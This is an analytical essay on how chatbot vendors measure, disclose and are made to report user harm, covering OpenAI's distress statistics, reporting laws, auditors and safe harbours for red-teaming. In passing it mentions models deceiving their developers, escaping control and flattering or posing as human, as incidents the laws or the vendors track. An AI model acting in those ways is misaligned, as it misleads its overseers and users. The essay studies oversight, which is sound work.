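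Voluntary disclosure can be incomplete even for simple products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings before and after American law required nutrition labels in 1994. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattiest did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once they had to carry labels, so shoppers had apparently not realised that a missing label suggested a high fat content. In laboratory games, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that people often hid unfavourable numbers, and that many of the people they played against were not suspicious enough of the missing information.

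Chatbot vendors have better reasons to stay silent than salad dressing makers did. Anyone can have a dressing tested in a laboratory, but an outsider can't check a harm rate that a vendor calculated from private conversations. The vendor with a rate of 10 could publish 2. Because there is no standard for what counts as harmful advice, even two truthful vendors can publish figures that mean different things.

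Publishing can also add to a vendor's legal costs. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several American states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, a few days after it filed to go public. Florida's attorney general had sued the company earlier that month over two shootings. According to OpenAI, The New York Times at one point demanded 1.4 billion private conversations in its copyright case. An internal estimate of how many users a chatbot had harmed would help any of these opponents, because it would show that the vendor knew about the harm. Lawsuits can therefore discourage vendors from measuring harm at all, since a vendor can't be made to hand over an estimate it never made.

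A modest loss of business from publishing is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose publishing loses a vendor as much business as 3.5 extra cases per 10,000 would. The vendor with 2 cases still publishes, because people would otherwise assume it had 6. The other four average 7, so the vendor with 4 would gain only 3 by publishing and stays silent, as do the rest. People then assume 7 for all four, which is too high for the vendor with 4 and too low for the one with 10.

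### How the most careful vendor can look worst

Suppose the vendors of the two invented assistants both publish figures for how many users receive harmful medical advice. The true rates are again 10 in 10,000 users for Assistant A and 20 in 10,000 for Assistant B. A's vendor pays physicians to search its conversations for cases, while B's vendor counts only the cases that people mention to customer support.

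| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Users who got harmful advice | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share of those cases that the vendor finds | 80% | 10% |
| Cases the vendor publishes | 800 | 80 |
| Published rate per 10,000 users | 8 | 2 |
| True rate per 10,000 users | 10 | 20 |

B looks four times as safe as A but is twice as dangerous, although neither vendor has lied. A vendor that makes its own system safer can also look worse if it gets better at detecting harm. Suppose A's vendor found only 40% of cases last year and published a rate of 4. If it then cut harmful advice by a quarter and doubled its rate of detection, its published rate would rise to 6, and newspapers could report a 50% increase in harm.

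An operator could correct for this with a method biologists use to count fish. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. At the reporting rates assumed earlier, the operator would receive about 80 genuine reports a year about A and 32 about B. Each vendor would first give an auditor a list of the cases it had found, and the auditor would then check which of the reported conversations were on it. If A's vendor had found 64 of the 80, it finds about 80% of cases, and dividing its published 8 by 0.8 gives the true rate of 10. If B's vendor had found 3 of the 32, dividing its published 2 by 3/32 gives about 21.

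The method assumes that people who report to the operator are no more likely than others to be on the vendor's list. But B's users might well complain to both customer support and the operator on the same day, which would make the overlap too large and the corrected figure too low, though still closer to the true figure than 2 is.

### What OpenAI has published about users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a rare case of a vendor publishing estimates of a serious problem among its users. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to identifying worrying conversations, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and estimated how common such conversations were in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) relates the percentages to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly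 users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1,200,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,200,000 |

Some people belong in more than one row. OpenAI also warned that small differences in method can change such figures a lot. For example, suppose 500 of every million users really show signs of psychosis, and a program catches 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3 in 10,000 of the others, that adds about 300 people, and the published figure is 0.07%. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 instead, the published figure for the same users is 0.14%. OpenAI explained this trade-off in a footnote but didn't state in the post how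 many people its own method wrongly flagged or missed.

These figures describe the state of the users but don't measure the quality of ChatGPT's answers or show whether it contributed to a crisis. OpenAI published only a relative improvement in the answers, estimating that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult mental health conversations. That could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 560,000 people received one response a week, about 20,000 responses would still fall short in the first case and about 2,000 in the second.

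OpenAI did publish absolute scores from its tests. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader judged 92% of the new model's responses acceptable, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. But the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that staff built these tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits the precision of any such score.

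#### Referrals to the police

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. One case that OpenAI linked to concerned a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his son. His lawyer denies the charge and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the court cannot assess ChatGPT's part in the conversation.

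OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, OpenAI committed only to sharing "meaningful findings", not to any particular figures. The safeguards will change in the meantime. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone fixates on violence, so a later fall in referrals might come from shorter conversations. Without a fixed definition and a denominator, readers of the first report won't be able to tell whether it did.

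OpenAI already publishes some counts regularly. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, in the first half of 2026. It also lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data. Publishing these totals exposed nobody, even though the subjects are extremely sensitive.

### Who reads the conversations

Some of a vendor's staff do read private conversations, mostly to find users who break the rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps:

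1. Automated systems, including classifiers and blocklists, flag a conversation or an account.
2. A trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour.
3. The reviewer dismisses it, bans the user or passes it on for a closer investigation.
4. Investigators rate the risk against set criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult cases.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

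Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* quotes an August 2025 post in which OpenAI described the reviewers as "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Sarah, a former reader, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

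More reviewers would help with threats, but they would not have found the woman with the sore calf. Reviewers look for dangerous users, and she broke no rule but received a faulty answer.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to pose as human. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, though it admits that some get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. If a vendor drew such conversations at random and had physicians grade the medical ones, it would have something close to the rating that the public lacks.

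Outsiders mostly learn about individual conversations after a disaster. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a Mother Jones investigation, which found that the school shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. Such investigations can show that something went terribly wrong, but not how often this happens.

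Employees can also reveal what a vendor knows, at some risk to themselves. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a press leak and say the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives their side of a disputed story. But it describes working closely with outside experts as a normal part of their jobs, and employees who no longer know what they may share will probably share less.

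### What the law makes vendors report

Several laws require AI developers to report incidents, or soon will. They apply to different developers and define an incident differently, but all cover serious events rather than everyday mistakes.

| Law | Who reports | What, and how soon | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Large developers' safety frameworks, and from 2027 a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
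| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Safety frameworks and the office's yearly reports |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The state | Safety frameworks, but nothing from the audits before 2028 |
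| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No individual reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or medical devices | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | National authorities | No individual reports |

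The last row has little effect yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. The New York law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

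SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Vendors must report critical safety incidents, which include harm from such a risk, deaths or injuries that result from stolen models or loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. If Assistant A gave harmful advice to 1,000 people in three months, each in a separate conversation, its vendor would have nothing to report. Members of the public can also report to the California office, but only about the same kinds of incident.

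The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious harm to one person's health, so the blood clot could in principle qualify. But the vendor would have to learn of the clot and connect it with the model, and the woman has told only her doctor and the reputation system. Even if the vendor reported it, the next person with a sore calf wouldn't see the report. None of these laws requires vendors to report how often a chatbot invents a court case, forgets instructions or flatters its users.

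A duty to report can backfire even for the incidents it covers. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors reason to avoid reporting, and they suggest making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. A developer that investigates thoroughly will find more that it has to report, so the most careful developer can look worst to a regulator too.

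### Testing without the vendor's help

Outsiders can learn some things about a chatbot by testing it. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, gave the product that rating in October 2026 after extensive testing. Testers can also examine how a vendor treats complaints. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened an account as an invented 13-year-old in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's EU form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of their 20 reports. Twenty reports from one account are a small sample, but they came through the channel that OpenAI recommends to European users.

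A vendor's contract can make such work risky. American law voids standard contract terms that stop customers from publishing reviews, including assessments of a product's performance, but it doesn't stop vendors from restricting how people test. OpenAI's terms, for example, have forbidden automatically extracting ChatGPT's output. A researcher can still send thousands of questions through the paid interface for programmers, but that tests only the model, not the app that the woman with the sore calf used.

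*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that vendors' terms discourage honest safety research because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. It proposes that vendors commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researcher follows the rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

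One objection is that criminals would also call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that vendors could let independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. They also want someone other than the vendor to decide what counts as good faith. These measures protect university laboratories better than they protect curious users, who may not know about disclosure rules until they have broken one.

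*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor had requested, also recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. SB 53, which became law about three months later, adopted versions of the last two but includes no safe harbour. Its whistleblower provisions mainly concern catastrophic dangers, so they would not clearly cover an employee who revealed that a chatbot often got medical questions wrong.

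### Audited user counts and exported histories

An operator would gain a lot from a reliable count of the people who use each system. Newspapers once had the same credibility problem because they exaggerated their circulation to charge more for advertisements. In 1914 American advertisers, agencies and publishers founded the Audit Bureau of Circulations, which agreed on definitions and checked the figures.

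The EU already requires a basic version of this. Its Digital Services Act makes online platforms and search engines publish their average number of monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI reported about 120 million users of ChatGPT's search feature under this rule in 2025. The figure doesn't cover other uses of ChatGPT or separate out people who asked about their health, but it shows that a law can make a vendor produce a count. An auditor would have to decide whether a "user" is a person or an account, and whether to count monthly and daily visitors equally.

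Users can also export their own records. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, and California has a similar law. ChatGPT and Claude both let users download their conversations, and the histories that Zaman and Garimella studied came from such files. ChatGPT's file has also recorded which model wrote each answer, so the woman could have used it to fill in the version line she had left blank. The file wouldn't show a change the vendor made without renaming the model.

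An operator could use these files without collecting them. A program on the user's computer could read the download, count the user's medical questions and send the operator only the total. Ten thousand volunteers running it every month would provide an independent check on a vendor's figures, but they wouldn't be typical users, and some would have deleted embarrassing conversations. Users could also alter the files unless the vendor signed them.

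The right to export has to cover the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. European law on moving data between services covers data that a person "provided", which a vendor might read as only the user's messages. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer is complaining about this gap.

### What public grades did to restaurants

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored restaurants out of 100 for years, but few diners saw the results. A score of 90 or more earned an A, a score in the 80s a B and a score in the 70s a C. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Compared with the period before grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

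Some cities in the county required restaurants to show the card, and others left it to the owner. Scores improved in both groups of cities, as the theory of unravelling predicts when an inspector has checked the score, every restaurant is graded on the same scale and customers can easily notice a missing card. Chatbot vendors' own figures aren't independently checked or reported on a common scale, and users can't easily notice when one is missing.

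It is less certain that the food became safer. Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reexamined that estimate with better data and found that the data did not support it. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. They fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

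Inspectors also became reluctant to give an 89. After the cards appeared, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90 or slightly more, so part of the 5% rise may have come from lenient scoring. The grades are therefore good evidence that compulsory public scores change what customers choose and what businesses do before an inspection, but weak evidence that they reduce illness. An operator that grades chatbots should publish the underlying rate with its range, because a vendor with 9.9 cases per 10,000 users will fight hard over a cut-off at 10.

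### Who should run the system and who should pay

A reputation system needs data from vendors and independence from them. Three arrangements strike that balance differently.

| | Vendor-run | Regulator-run | Independent body with compelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects reports | The vendor | A government agency | A body outside both |
| Access to usage logs | Complete | Whatever the law allows | Counts and samples that the law specifies |
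| Who pays | The vendor | Taxpayers or fees | A levy on vendors |
| Main strength | Fast and cheap | Can fine a vendor that refuses | Can publish unwelcome results and still has a denominator |
| Main weakness | Nobody can check it | Small budgets, and reports may stay secret | Needs a new law |

A vendor could start publishing reputation figures now, because it already has the data. Anthropic has published detailed postmortems of some of its own failures, but it decided when to publish them, and nothing obliges a vendor to publish the next one. A vendor whose figures are getting worse can redefine them or stop publishing them. If outsiders can't audit the figures, even an honest vendor gets little credit for good ones, so it has little reason to spend money on producing them.

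A regulator can make every vendor use the same definitions and punish those that refuse, and it will probably outlast a charity that depends on grants. But Gailmard and colleagues explain that regulators have little money and few technical experts, and that companies cite trade secrets to keep information from them. The US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, the year in which Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone reached billions of dollars. Elections can change an agency's priorities, which would make its ratings harder to compare over many years. Many users would not want to send the government an account of their illness or drug use. A regulator may also publish very little. California's SB 53, for example, exempts incident reports from requests under the state's public records law.

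An independent body would collect users' reports in confidence, run the random surveys and publish the results. A law would require vendors to give it user counts, dates of changes and answers to standard questions about their logs. Vendors would keep the conversations and share only totals, as in the FDA's Sentinel system. The body could not punish anyone, which should make people more willing to report, as with NASA's reporting system for pilots. Its auditors would compare vendors' lists of known cases with users' reports to see which vendors were searching thoroughly for problems.

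The objections to it are mostly practical. As of December 2026, no such law exists for chatbots, and vendors facing lawsuits would resist one. The vendors would still calculate the totals, so the body would need enough skilled auditors to catch false ones. A single body could also make a mistake that misleads everyone. If the law applied only to the largest vendors, people would know least about products from small vendors, which have the least money for safety. But the smallest vendors might not be able to afford to comply if they were included.

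#### Paying for the auditors

An independent body can lose its independence through its funding, and Arena already earns much of its income from companies it ranks. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of how much the source of the money matters. Each factory in the study, in the Indian state of Gujarat, had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. The auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it.

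In an experiment covering 473 factories, researchers changed how a randomly chosen group was audited. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accurate results. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The results are still a reason to be wary of any audit of AI developers in which the developer picks and pays the auditor, such as those due in Illinois from 2028.

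A small levy on vendors, in proportion to their number of users, would cover payments to survey respondents. If the body surveyed 20,000 people about each of ten chatbots four times a year, and paid them $5 per survey, the payments would come to $4 million. One cent a year for each of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users would raise over $9 million. The law would have to fix the rate so that a vendor couldn't cut its payment after a bad quarter.
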